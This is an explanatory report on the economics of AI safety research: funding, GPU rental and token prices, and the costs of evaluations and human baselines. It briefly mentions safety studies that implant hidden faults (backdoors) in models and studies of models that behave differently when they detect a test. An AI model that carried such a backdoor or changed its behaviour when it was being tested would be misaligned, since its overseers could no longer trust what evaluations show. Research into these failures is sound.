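# Rising costs of AI safety research: compute, model access and salaries

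## What a dollar of AI safety research pays for

AI safety research is the study of how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how people could prevent it. Companies that build the most capable systems, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, have their own safety teams. Nonprofits, university groups, government institutes and independent researchers do the work outside these companies, and private donors pay for a large part of that work. The main donor is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered roughly $40 million over five months for 21 areas of technical research, in grants typically of $50,000 to $5 million.

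Such grants mostly buy people, computing and access to AI models. The Open Philanthropy call named salaries, paid use of the newest models, cloud computing and data that human workers produce. *Research Grants 2025*, from the Cooperative AI Foundation, a smaller funder, has a similar list: research staff, software and computing, travel, publication fees, and at most 10% for overhead. The input price is the cost of one unit of any of these, such as an hour of chip rental or a year of a researcher's work. The input quantity is the number of units one study uses.

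Organisations count staff in full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is one person working full time for a year, or several part-time workers whose hours add up to that. The usual measure of pay is total compensation, which is the salary, bonus and equity a person receives in a year. Equity matters because AI companies, unlike nonprofits, can pay partly in shares.

Computing means time on the specialised chips, usually called GPUs, that train and run AI models. Cloud providers rent out these chips by the GPU-hour, which is one chip for one hour.

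A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Its developer usually keeps the parameters (the numbers that training produced) private and sells use of the model through an API, an interface that lets a customer's program send text and receive the answer. The developer bills by the token, a unit of text equal to about three quarters of an English word. Anybody can download an open-weight model's parameters and run the model on their own or rented hardware, so its user pays for chips or pays a hosting company by the token. Some model access comes as in-kind support, meaning free model use, credits or computing given instead of money. MATS, a nonprofit that trains new safety researchers, lists a November 2025 award from Google on its *Financial Transparency* page, under non-cash donations of compute credits, with an estimated value of $100,000.

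### Five kinds of work and what they buy

Spending on policy and theory research goes mostly to salaries. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes its research as primarily thinking about how to reduce conflict between powerful AI systems. Its *CLR Budget 2024* set aside $2.15 million of $3.75 million (57%) for employees and $252,000 (7%) for computing, which was less than it set aside for office costs. Doubling the computing budget would have added about as much to the group's costs as a 12% rise in staff costs. Forethought, which studies how society might handle superintelligent AI, sought $3.9 million in its *2025 Fundraiser*. Its main worry was that a shortfall would leave it hiring or supporting fewer researchers than it thought best.

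Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model. They need its parameters and intermediate calculations, which paid interfaces do not normally expose, so researchers outside the AI companies work on open-weight models. They spend their money on staff and GPU-hours, and very little on tokens. Modest hardware is often enough, because frontier performance becomes available on consumer hardware within a year, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. They cannot buy access to the internals of the newest closed models. There is little cost data on interpretability work, since the papers that itemise their spending tend to be evaluations.

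Short tests through a paid interface are the cheapest experiments. The researcher sends a model a list of questions and scores the answers. An evaluation run is one pass of a model or agent through a set of test tasks. GPQA Diamond, for example, is a set of graduate-level science questions. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) estimates that running it at April 2025 prices costs $81 on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, $1.09 on the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 and 57 cents on Meta's Llama 3.2, also open-weight. All of these sums are small next to a researcher's salary, although the choice of model changes the cost by a factor of more than a hundred.

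An agent is a model that acts over many steps: it reads files, runs commands, uses other software and tries again when something fails. Every step uses tokens, so long tests of agents shift spending from people towards model access. On the same April 2025 price list, one run of GAIA Level 3, a set of hard tasks for AI assistants, cost $9 on DeepSeek-R1 and $1,265 on GPT-4.5, about sixteen times as much as the science questions. A single run is seldom enough. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts one pass through a common software-engineering test at several hundred dollars for a frontier model and notes that a development cycle may involve dozens of passes. Building a test can also cost more than running it. For *DRBench Pro* (2026), a test of agents that write research reports, model calls cost $1,611 to build 144 cases and $261 for Claude Opus 5 to answer them.

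Some safety studies involve training models. In its call, for example, Open Philanthropy asked for studies in which researchers implant a hidden fault in a model and then check whether standard safety training removes it. The more ambitious such a study is, the more GPU-hours it needs. A small project can still be cheap, and it may use all three inputs. *ResearchGym* (2026) has AI agents work on real machine-learning research problems, and one pass through it costs over $300 in model credits and about $360 in time on an A100, an older Nvidia chip. At the other end of the scale, Open Philanthropy wanted anyone proposing a more transparent kind of language model to build one at least on the level of Pythia, a family of open research models, which means training a language model from scratch.

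| Kind of work | Largest inputs | Must it use the newest models? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy or theory | People | No |
| Interpretability on open-weight models | People, GPU-hours | No, and it usually cannot |
| Short tests through a paid interface | People, then tokens | Often |
| Long tests of agents | Tokens, people | Usually |
| Studies that train models | GPU-hours, people | Seldom |

The table's categories are rough, and many projects fit two rows. Fellowship budgets give some idea of how funding for a junior technical researcher divides between pay and computing. For summer 2026 MATS offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 of computing over twelve weeks, or 80 cents of computing for each dollar of stipend. In the autumn it offered $5,000 and $8,000 a month, or $1.60 per dollar. For the cohort that starts in January 2027 it offers a monthly stipend of $6,400 and, on the technical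 tracks, up to $16,000 a month of computing, or as much as $2.50 per dollar. Anthropic's fellowship, whose fellows mainly use open models and public interfaces as an outsider would, is closer to one to one, with $3,850 a week in stipend and about $15,000 a month for computing. These figures are allowances, not records of spending, and a stipend is lower than a salary, so the ratios overstate computing's share of costs at an established organisation. The ratio at MATS has still risen sharply, but these figures don't show whether computing became more expensive or fellows began to use more of it.

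### The claim, and three questions inside it

The claim under examination is that a given dollar buys less AI safety research each year. It runs together three questions.

1. Have input prices risen?
2. Does each study need more input than it used to?
3. Has research productivity changed? Research productivity is the research obtained from a fixed bundle of inputs.

Price and quantity are easy to confuse because a bill shows only their product. In an invented example, a small group tests an AI agent on 200 tasks. It buys tokens for the agent and rents chips to run an open-weight model that checks the agent's work. A year later, the group repeats the test with a newer agent, which works on each task for much longer and leaves a longer record to check.

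| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 10 million | 100 million |
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $5 |
| GPU-hours | 100 | 200 |
| Price per GPU-hour | $3 | $2 |
| Total bill | $400 | $900 |

Both unit prices fell, but the bill more than doubled. The second study would have cost $1,600 at year-one prices, so larger quantities alone would have quadrupled the bill. Lower prices then cut that figure by a little under half. Repeating the original study on the original agent would have cost the group $250 at the new prices.

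The group's dollar bought fewer studies of the newest agent in year two. But the money may have been better spent that year if the second study revealed much more than the first, which can't be determined from spending records. The questions about quantity and productivity also overlap. If a study needs ten times the tokens to reach an equally useful finding, research productivity has fallen, and counting that change under both questions would count it twice. AI agents that write code and run experiments raise productivity if they let one researcher finish more work in a year.

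A whole organisation buys many inputs whose prices change at different rates. A cost index combines these changes into an average, weighted by each input's share of the budget. It can be used to answer the question about prices, but not the other two.

### Two prices for the same technology

The constant-capability price of AI, which is the price of reaching a fixed level of performance with the cheapest model that can do so, has fallen sharply. The frontier price, which is the price of using the best model available at the time, has risen sharply. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated both from April 2024 to November 2025 by multiplying the tokens that models used on standard tests by token prices at the time. The constant-capability price fell by a factor of five to ten a year, while the cost of running the record-holding model rose by a factor of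 three to eighteen. The second range is wide partly because few models hold a record, with only seven doing so in their science-question sample.

The two trends are compatible because the best scores have come from larger models that use more tokens per answer, even as each token gets cheaper. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the recent improvement to developers letting models use more computing power to produce intermediate steps before answering.

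For many buyers, the constant-capability price is the relevant one. A firm that wants its invoices sorted can wait a year and pay a fraction of today's price. A safety researcher who wants to know whether the newest model can help with a cyberattack, or whether it behaves differently when it detects a test, needs to study that model rather than an older, cheaper one. Cottier (2025) argues in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that waiting also defeats the purpose of testing, because a capability soon becomes cheap after it appears at the frontier, and then many people have it. Testing is useful before that happens, while the capability is still expensive. Cottier guessed that thorough and timely testing would cost perhaps millions of dollars a year.

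That argument applies to less of the field than it may seem to. Theory does not need the newest model, and researchers can develop a method for reading a model's internals on an old one, although somebody must eventually check that it works on newer models. Researchers also economise. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026), a study of agents that find test answers online, ran commercial agents on only 200 questions because of the expense. Google's agent alone cost $200. The study did its main analysis on Tongyi DeepResearch, which was cheaper and had the advantage of observable search steps, but it could then only spot-check whether its findings held for the commercial products.

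### What each kind of evidence can show

The measured change in AI prices depends on what is held constant. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found that posted token prices fell about 7% a year for the same models and about 40% a year after adjusting for capability, but could not establish that the quality-adjusted price of a completed task fell at all. List prices also leave out discounts and don't show how much a study uses.

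Recorded experiment costs reflect both the quantity of resources used and their price. One way to separate the two is to value every run at a single frozen price list, as *AstaBench* (2025), a set of tests for AI agents that assist with science, does. Differences in cost then come from the amount and type of model use. Published figures tend to cover the final runs and leave out salaries and abandoned attempts.

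Testimony from evaluators is the main evidence on things without a price, such as early access to an unreleased model or permission to publish the results. It can establish that an obstacle exists, but it is poor evidence of how common the obstacle is or whether it is growing. Evaluators who are raising money also have some reason to stress their difficulties.

Pay data record what employers offer or report. Average pay at a nonprofit may rise because the same skill costs more or because the nonprofit has hired more senior people. Equity in a private AI company adds uncertainty because few outsiders can observe the share price.

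Accounts and budgets supply the weights for a cost index, but they are weaker evidence of price changes, because a growing organisation spends more even if prices stay the same. Grant labels can also mislead about spending. Epoch AI's *Support Us* page lists a $600,000 grant for computing in July 2026 and $22.7 million of general support in October. General support can also pay for computing, so these amounts don't show how much Epoch AI spent on computing. Donated credits may not appear in a cash budget.

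Economic models show what follows from assumptions about prices, productivity and timing. For example, they can be used to work out whether a donor who expects costs to rise should give now or invest and give later. They can also show which assumption the answer depends on, but checking whether that assumption is true requires the other evidence.

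## Market prices for chips and model use

The H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, has the easiest price to follow over time because cloud providers have rented it out in large numbers since 2023. It belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, along with the H200, which has the same processor but more memory. The B200 and B300 belong to the newer Blackwell generation.

SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, surveys more than 100 providers, buyers and sellers every month about the price of renting an H100 for a year. Its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists the middle half of the prices they report.

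| Period | One-year contract, per GPU-hour | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 | $3.05 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $2.20–2.50 | $2.35 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $1.80–2.10 | $1.95 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $1.70 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $1.78 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | $2.35 |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | $2.40 |

The price of H100 time fell 44% from early 2023 to October 2025 and then rose 38% in five months. The rise only returned it to its spring 2024 level, still about a fifth below that of early 2023.

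Few people in the industry expected chip rental prices to start rising. In 2025 SemiAnalysis called chip rental a buyers' market, with many small cloud providers competing for the same customers, and expected prices to keep falling. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just said that once Blackwell chips shipped in volume "you couldn't even give Hoppers away". A year later, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* forecast further price rises.

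The size of the increase is uncertain. TrendForce, a market research company, cited Chinese sources who thought it was less than 40%. They reported typical H100 rents rising by about half, from 50,000–60,000 yuan to 80,000–90,000, but the later figure includes the cost of rack space, so the two are not directly comparable.

### Why an old chip became more expensive

Chip rental prices normally fall as faster chips arrive. SemiAnalysis attributes the reversal mainly to demand. Many more companies were running open-weight models, AI companies needed chips to serve their customers, and agents used far more computing than chatbots. The H100 was still good enough for much of this work, and for some training jobs it gave the best performance per dollar.

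Supply tightened at the same time. In early 2026 the contract prices of some memory chips were heading for four to five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised prices by more than the extra cost, and some operators delayed or abandoned new installations. AI companies also renewed the leases on their old Hopper chips, in some cases until 2028, so those chips did not return to the market. According to TrendForce's sources, one owner bought an H200 system for 2.45 million yuan in February 2025, and more than a year later it was worth 3 million yuan.

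From February 2026, SemiAnalysis listed H100s without a long contract as sold out. When it looked for 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had none. A price series doesn't record such shortages, which can leave a research group with a grant but no chips to spend it on.

### Which price a research group pays

To get the one-year price, customers must commit for a year and pay about a quarter in advance. At the March 2026 midpoint, eight H100s (the usual number in one server) cost about $165,000 for the year, with about $41,000 due at the start. Many safety projects last a few months and need chips in bursts, so they usually rent on demand, by the hour and without a commitment, which normally costs more.

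Measures of short-term prices also disagree. In mid-October 2026, an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 per GPU-hour, while the median advertised on-demand rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The index covers neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, and gives larger rentals more weight. The median comes from 36 listings by 34 providers, whether or not anyone rented at those rates. The 29% gap therefore combines the effects of discounts, contract terms and the choice of providers.

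Nebius, a large AI cloud provider based in Amsterdam, raised its on-demand rates for selected Nvidia chips by 17% to 21% from 1 October 2026. According to Asianet Newsable, the hourly price rose from $3.85 to $4.50 for the H100, from $4.50 to $5.40 for the H200, from $7.15 to $8.50 for the B200 and from $7.85 to $9.50 for the B300. Gopal and Jayaprakash of Reuters reported that this was the company's second increase in three months, and that customers who reserve large clusters for several months can get discounts.

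The $16,000 a month that MATS offers some fellows for computing would rent eight H100s around the clock at the October transaction price, but fewer than five at Nebius's new rate.

Posted prices also react late. A provider typically keeps its on-demand rate unchanged until its chips sit idle or sell out, so the rate stays flat for months and then jumps. SemiAnalysis's composite H100 index combines market prices with its survey and gives more weight to the big general-purpose clouds. The index stayed between $2.80 and $2.84 from October 2025 to March 2026 while the one-year contract price rose 38%, so the shortage was not visible in the index alone.

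Most of the firms that publish these figures also have a commercial interest in the market. SemiAnalysis arranges some rentals and sells the detailed data. Ornn, which publishes another widely quoted index, announced in May 2026 that it would launch futures contracts on chip rental with the exchange operator ICE, according to LeoDex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows*. A futures business gains from volatile prices and public attention, whether prices rise or fall. Nebius has a more obvious interest, because customers who expect rents to rise will sign contracts sooner and for longer. S&P Global Energy, which has long reported prices for oil, gas and power, has started daily price assessments for four Nvidia chips. It also sells its data, and the series is too new to show a trend.

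### Newer chips and the fall in November 2026

Rents for newer chips rose much faster than rents for the H100. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, used Ornn's data to calculate the increases since January 2026. Its figures, which Asianet Newsable reported in the autumn, were 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than in January.

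Much of the B200's price rise came within six weeks, as Ornn's index went from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95. The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz noticed that jumps in the price tended to coincide with major AI model releases. This suggests that releases may push prices up, but they were frequent enough that some would have coincided with price rises anyway.

The market for Blackwell chips weakened in November. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* reports that an index for the B300 fell from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. The index comes from Liquid Compute, a startup building an exchange for computing capacity. The United States had announced tighter limits on Chinese companies' use of advanced chips abroad, and Asian data centres that had expected Chinese customers were looking for American ones. The B300 price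 was still 58% higher than a year earlier, when it was $4.55.

Reports of a much steeper fall are based on little evidence. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* is the source of a widely repeated claim that rents on multi-year contracts for some advanced chips dropped 30% to 40% within weeks. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, a Taiwanese account of that report, attributes the figure to one executive at a company that runs AI models for customers. The head of another such company, Featherless AI, had signed leases of three to five years at up to 20% below October's average. Ornn's on-demand B200 price fell 8.8% between 8 and 24 November, and SemiAnalysis saw a similar drop followed by a small rebound.

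Prices may also have fallen only for smaller orders. The Chinese news agency 财联社, in *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), reported that SpaceX had cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. Elon Musk confirmed the cut but said prices for the large clusters used in training were still rising. Safety researchers outside the AI companies almost always rent small clusters, so they would benefit first from such a glut.

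The H100's rental price was not yet falling at the end of the month. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put it at $2.95 on 28 November, up 2.1% in a week. Small providers did have some bargains, though. On 3 December the comparison page *Cloud GPU Rental Live $/GB VRAM-hr & $/GPU-hr Index (Spot & On-Demand)* tracked 82 offers for various chips, 24 of them at least 20% below their median price over the previous 90 days. The page earns commission on rentals. Many of its offers are for time on other people's machines, which may suit a student's experiment better than a long training run.

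### What an hour of chip time buys

Newer chips do more computation in an hour, so a higher price per GPU-hour doesn't always mean a higher price for computation. Training commonly uses 16-bit arithmetic, and by Nvidia's specifications, a B200 performs about 2.3 times as many 16-bit operations per second as an H100. Dividing the B200's hourly rent by 2.3 gives its price for the computation an H100 does in an hour.

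| Price source | H100, one hour | B200, one hour | B200, same computation as one H100-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nebius, posted rate from 1 October 2026 | $4.50 | $8.50 | $3.70 |
| EconoTimes, reading of 28 November 2026 | $2.95 | $9.52 | $4.14 |

At Nebius's prices, computation was 18% cheaper on the new chip, the B200, than on the older one. On the November reading, it was 40% more expensive. In early March, when Ornn's index put the B200 at $2.31, the same computation cost only about $1. The B200 was a bargain for researchers who could get it that month, but no longer was by autumn.

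Performance on real jobs seldom matches a chip's specifications. Some jobs, often including running a large model, depend more on how much memory a chip has and how quickly it can read that memory than on its processor speed. On 28 November the H200 cost $6.88 an hour, more than twice as much as the H100. The two have the same processor, so renters were paying the difference for memory. S&P Global Energy assesses prices in dollars per million output tokens as well as per GPU-hour. The per-token prices should eventually make it easier to compare chips for running models, but they won't help much with training or interpretability, where the output is not text.

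### Token prices

Token prices, by contrast, fell in 2026, as Phillips (2026) pointed out in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*. How far they fell depends on whether one tracks the price of a given level of ability, a developer's best model or the average purchase.

The price of a fixed level of capability has fallen fastest. Epoch AI estimated in *LLM Inference Prices Have Fallen Rapidly but Unequally Across Tasks* (2025) that the price per token of matching a given test score fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the test and the score, with a median of 50. The price of matching the original GPT-4 on graduate-level science questions fell by a factor of about 40 a year. The steepest declines were the most recent, and Epoch AI was less confident that those would continue. Gundlach and colleagues' estimate, a factor of five to ten a year, is lower partly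 because they also counted how many tokens each model used.

The list prices of successive flagship models fell far less. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for GPT-4 in March 2023 and $10 for GPT-5 in August 2025. Anthropic charged $75 for Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, the same for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and $25 for Claude Opus 4.5 that November. Both companies' prices roughly halved each year on average, but neither fell steadily. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, cost $150 per million output tokens, more than twice GPT-4's launch price. A researcher who always tested the newest model would have ended up paying less per token, but not necessarily less in total.

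Most figures for 2026 are averages of what buyers paid. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports that the average price per token on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many different models, fell 83% between the weeks of 5 January and 16 November. Spending still rose 7.6-fold because customers used 44 times as many tokens. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that the average price of large models fell 39% from October to November alone. Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) cites a smaller drop, of 21%, in the average price per million tokens for businesses that use Ramp, a corporate card company, as reported by Ramp's economists.

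An average like this can fall without any model getting cheaper. If a customer buys all its tokens from a model that costs $10 per million, then moves 90% of its use to one that costs $1, its average price drops 81% although both list prices are unchanged. Such a shift probably explains part of the fall in 2026. Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, told Axios that companies can now get a lot of work done with a fairly cheap model. The Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, in *AI* (2026), attributes the decline to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Of these two causes, only the price war helps someone who has to use the best model.

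It is unclear how long low token prices can last while chips cost more to rent. Better software and newer chips produce more tokens per hour, so both trends can continue for a time. But developers may also be selling cheaply to win customers. OpenAI's operating loss was about $13.5 billion in a recent quarter, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Freedom Bunker. That loss includes pay in shares, and presumably the cost of developing new models, so it doesn't show that OpenAI loses money on each token. It does mean that current prices depend partly on investors' willingness to fund losses.

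### Which research gains

The falling price of a given level of capability helps safety researchers most when they use AI as a tool and don't need the best model. A group might have a model sort through 100,000 transcripts for signs of deception, or grade another model's answers. Once a cheap model can do this reliably, the group gets the full benefit of the falling price. Methods research on older or smaller models benefits in the same way.

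Tests of the newest models gain much less, because their cost follows the flagship's list price unless the developer provides free credits.

Interpretability and training studies, whose costs depend on chip rents, became more expensive in 2026. Rents for H100s and older chips, which are still enough for work on small models, rose by about a third over the year. Rents for the higher-memory chips needed to study the largest open-weight models more than doubled. Better small models offset some of the increase by letting researchers study more capable systems on the same hardware, but they don't help with questions about what changes as models get larger.

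## What evaluations and experiments cost to run

The price of a token is only one part of what a test costs. The bill for an evaluation is roughly:

Bill = (tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × price per token) + grading + infrastructure + human comparison runs

Researchers choose how many tasks to set and how often to repeat each one. Repeats are often needed because a model may pass a task once and fail it the next time. Epoch AI runs many of its tests 8 to 16 times on each model, according to Gundlach and colleagues.

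Grading costs almost nothing when a program can check the answer, but many tests of professional work use a second AI model as the judge. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), a large collection of agent test results, reports 60,187 checks in a legal test with 1,000 tasks. A model makes these checks, about 60 per task, and must repeat them for every agent tested.

Infrastructure means the machines an agent works on and any chips its experiments need. In ResearchGym, a test of machine-learning research, chip time cost slightly more than model credits. In human comparison runs, testers pay people to attempt the same tasks as the agent, to learn how hard the tasks are.

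### Why long tasks are so expensive

The cost of running an agent rises faster than the length of its task. At each step, the agent's software normally sends the model the whole record of its work so far, so the model rereads the early steps each time. If each step adds 2,000 tokens to the record, a run of 50 steps sends the model about 2.6 million tokens in total, and a run of 100 steps sends about 10.1 million, about four times as many. Text that the model has recently read costs around a tenth of the normal price, but even with that discount, the input for the longer run costs nearly three and a half times as much.

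Harder tasks also tend to need more steps. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error, makes new tasks possible largely by helping the model make good use of longer outputs. If so, evaluators have to let a new model run for longer to see what it can do.

### *The Price of Progress*

The best evidence on how these costs have changed comes from Gundlach and colleagues. They took models' scores and token counts from Epoch AI's public test records. They took prices from archived pages of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, using the lowest price that any provider charged at the time. They then multiplied token counts by prices to get the cost of one run.

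They did this for three tests: GPQA Diamond, the set of science questions described earlier; practice papers for AIME, an American mathematics competition; and SWE-bench Verified, in which agents try to fix 500 real software faults.

They then fitted an equation to each test:

log(cost of the test) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time + error

The logit of a score is ln(score ÷ (1 − score)). It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where an extra point is harder to gain. β₂ measures how fast the cost changes over time for models with the same score. The main estimates leave out any model that was both worse and more expensive than an earlier one, since a buyer had little reason to choose it.

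| Test | Yearly fall in cost, best-value models | 90% interval | Price points | Yearly fall, all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 53 | 3.8-fold |
| AIME practice papers | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 42 | 7.0-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | 13 | 1.6-fold |

A factor below 1 means the price rose, so the software data are consistent with prices not having fallen. This matters because SWE-bench Verified is the only one of the three benchmarks that tests agents, and most of the expensive safety tests are tests of agents.

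The price fell fastest for the most capable models, dropping 31-fold a year in the group with the highest science scores and 1.7-fold in the lowest group. Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the causes by looking at open-weight models, whose prices should stay close to the cost of running them because many companies can host them. For these models, the price on the science and mathematics tests fell a little under fivefold a year. After allowing for cheaper hardware, the fall was about threefold a year, which they attribute to better models and software. Some of the faster fall among closed models probably came from shrinking profit margins, which can't shrink forever.

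The cost of running the record-holding model rose an estimated 3- to 18-fold a year, based on only five to seven models per test. About half of the measured progress on the science questions came with higher spending. The scores of the best-value models rose 1.30 logit points a year, but only 0.68 after adjusting for the cost of the run. The effect was much smaller in mathematics and software.

Evaluators who must test every important new model, whether or not it sets a record, may care more about the average bill. That average rose for GPQA Diamond. SWE-bench Verified seems to be an exception, with a roughly constant average, although the caption to the paper's chart describes an increase. There are only 21 price points from 19 models, and a run on some of those models cost thousands of dollars. The data show only that cheaper tokens did not clearly reduce the average bill for testing software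 agents.

### The price of a completed task

Zhu tried to measure the price of a completed task across the whole market, adjusted for each model's capability. The August 2026 version of the paper reported a result, but the November version withdrew it because the data could not support it.

Zhu multiplied each model's list price by the number of output tokens it needed for a fixed set of tests, then estimated how that cost changed at constant capability. The result depends on how many months of data go into each estimate. With a 7-month window, the cost rose 120% a year between September 2025 and July 2026. With the 13-month window that Zhu had chosen in advance, it fell 38% a year. The longer window takes longer to fill, so the second series covers only March to July 2026, and the two results differ partly because they describe different months. Both are very imprecise. The 95% interval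 for the 13-month series runs from a 77% fall to an 86% rise.

The index's main weakness is its token counts, which Artificial Analysis measured once, in July or August 2026, and which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month. The index therefore can't show when a model starts using more or fewer tokens per task, which is one of the main things a safety researcher would want to know.

Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the price of reaching a given level of AI performance was falling 13-fold a year. The estimate is based on the cheapest combination of model, reasoning setting and token limit that reaches that level. Zhu's data include only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's list of cheapest options, so they neither support nor contradict the estimate.

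### What researchers have actually paid

*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* lists prices from April 2025, which are already out of date. The list comes from the maintainers of Inspect Evals, a free library of more than 70 tests that the UK AI Security Institute helped to set up. Besides the science questions and GAIA, it covers Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. One run of Cybench cost $197 on GPT-4.5, $2.26 on Llama 3.2 and $1.57 on DeepSeek-R1. Llama was the cheapest of the three models on the science questions, which need only short answers, but it cost more than DeepSeek-R1 on both agent tests, GAIA and Cybench.

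More recent figures come from the OpenHands Index, a public record of what it costs to run models through one agent program. *EarlyEval* reproduces the index's costs as of June 2026, each for a single pass.

| Test | Tasks | Claude 5 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 500 | $715 | $760 | $935 |
| SWT-bench (writing tests that expose faults) | 500 | $735 | $460 | $810 |
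| Commit0 (writing whole software libraries) | 54 | $674 | $300 | $64 |
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 165 | $1,305 | $122 | $297 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal (faults that involve images) | 517 | $2,270 | $1,453 | $641 |

Running all three models on all five tests once would cost about $11,500, or 72% of the most MATS will give a fellow for a month of compute. Making three attempts per task would raise the cost to nearly $35,000.

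Costs differ between models by more than list prices would suggest. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most expensive of the three at fixing software faults, but on Commit0 it cost less than a tenth as much as Claude 5. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 cost less than a tenth as much as Claude 5, and less than a tenth of what GPT-4.5 had cost 14 months earlier on GAIA's hardest level alone. The comparison with GPT-4.5 is loose because the agent software and mix of tasks differed, but it shows that a newer flagship can be much cheaper to test. An evaluator who budgets from last year's bill could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

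Krsteski and colleagues spent about $10,000 on new runs for Messier. They tested five models on six sets of professional and scientific work, with 1,970 tasks in total, which comes to about $1 an attempt if each model tried each task once. They also cite a price of roughly $40,000 for a large, up-to-date sweep, referring to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which recorded over 21,000 agent runs on nine tests. That would be just under $2 a run. Neither sum is large next to a year's salary, but a small group could afford such a sweep only occasionally, and new models come out every few weeks.

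In late 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Gundlach and colleagues cite this as an example of how much some record scores cost to produce.

The expense also limits what researchers can find. To save money, *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* tested three commercial agents on 100 questions each from a medical exam, while it tested the open agent on 1,273. Google's agent visited pages that contained both the question and its answer for 60% of the questions, but with a sample of 100, that figure has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Another commercial agent, Valyu, had no such leaks on the medical exam, but its rate was 78% on questions drawn from medical research papers, which it searches. A study that could afford only the medical exam would have missed those leaks.

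### Test materials and human comparisons

Some tests require expensive materials before any model is run. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Chris Canal, who heads the testing company EquiStamp, said a client had asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, Canal said, the company would have to buy information about such flaws on the exploit market, where one can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and the Russian and North Korean governments also bid.

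At those prices, 20 flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million. The price is one prospective buyer's estimate, and not every cyber test needs secret flaws. But published flaws make a weaker test, because the model may have read about them during training. Secret flaws also stop being useful for testing once somebody publishes or fixes them, so testers would have to keep buying new ones. One frontier AI company dismissed the concern and told Canal that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet. That would save money, but the test would involve attacking real systems.

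Human comparison runs become more expensive as AI agents improve. METR, a nonprofit, rates models by the length of the software tasks they can complete, measured in the time human programmers need. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour. One person's attempt at a 160-hour task would therefore cost at least $8,000, more than running Claude 5 once through all five tests in the table above. Lee also doubts that METR could find enough experienced programmers, since many would have to leave their jobs for several weeks.

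In April 2026, the hardest tasks in METR's collection took people about 30 hours, and the best models could already do some of them. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take people about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR needed longer tasks to set a useful upper limit on the model's ability, no matter how many times it repeated the existing ones.

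These are mostly fixed costs, though. METR can reuse a human comparison run for every model it tests afterwards, so an $8,000 run used for 20 models costs $400 per model. The saving depends on how long the task stays useful, and testers need new tasks sooner when models improve faster.

### Stopping runs early

Researchers can reduce these bills in several ways, sometimes by a large amount. *EarlyEval* describes software that stops an agent as soon as its result looks certain. The software uses records of other agents on the same test to train two small statistical models, one to recognise runs heading for success and one to recognise runs heading for failure. After each step of a new run, each model estimates the probability of its outcome. If either estimate passes a set threshold, the software ends the run and records the predicted result.

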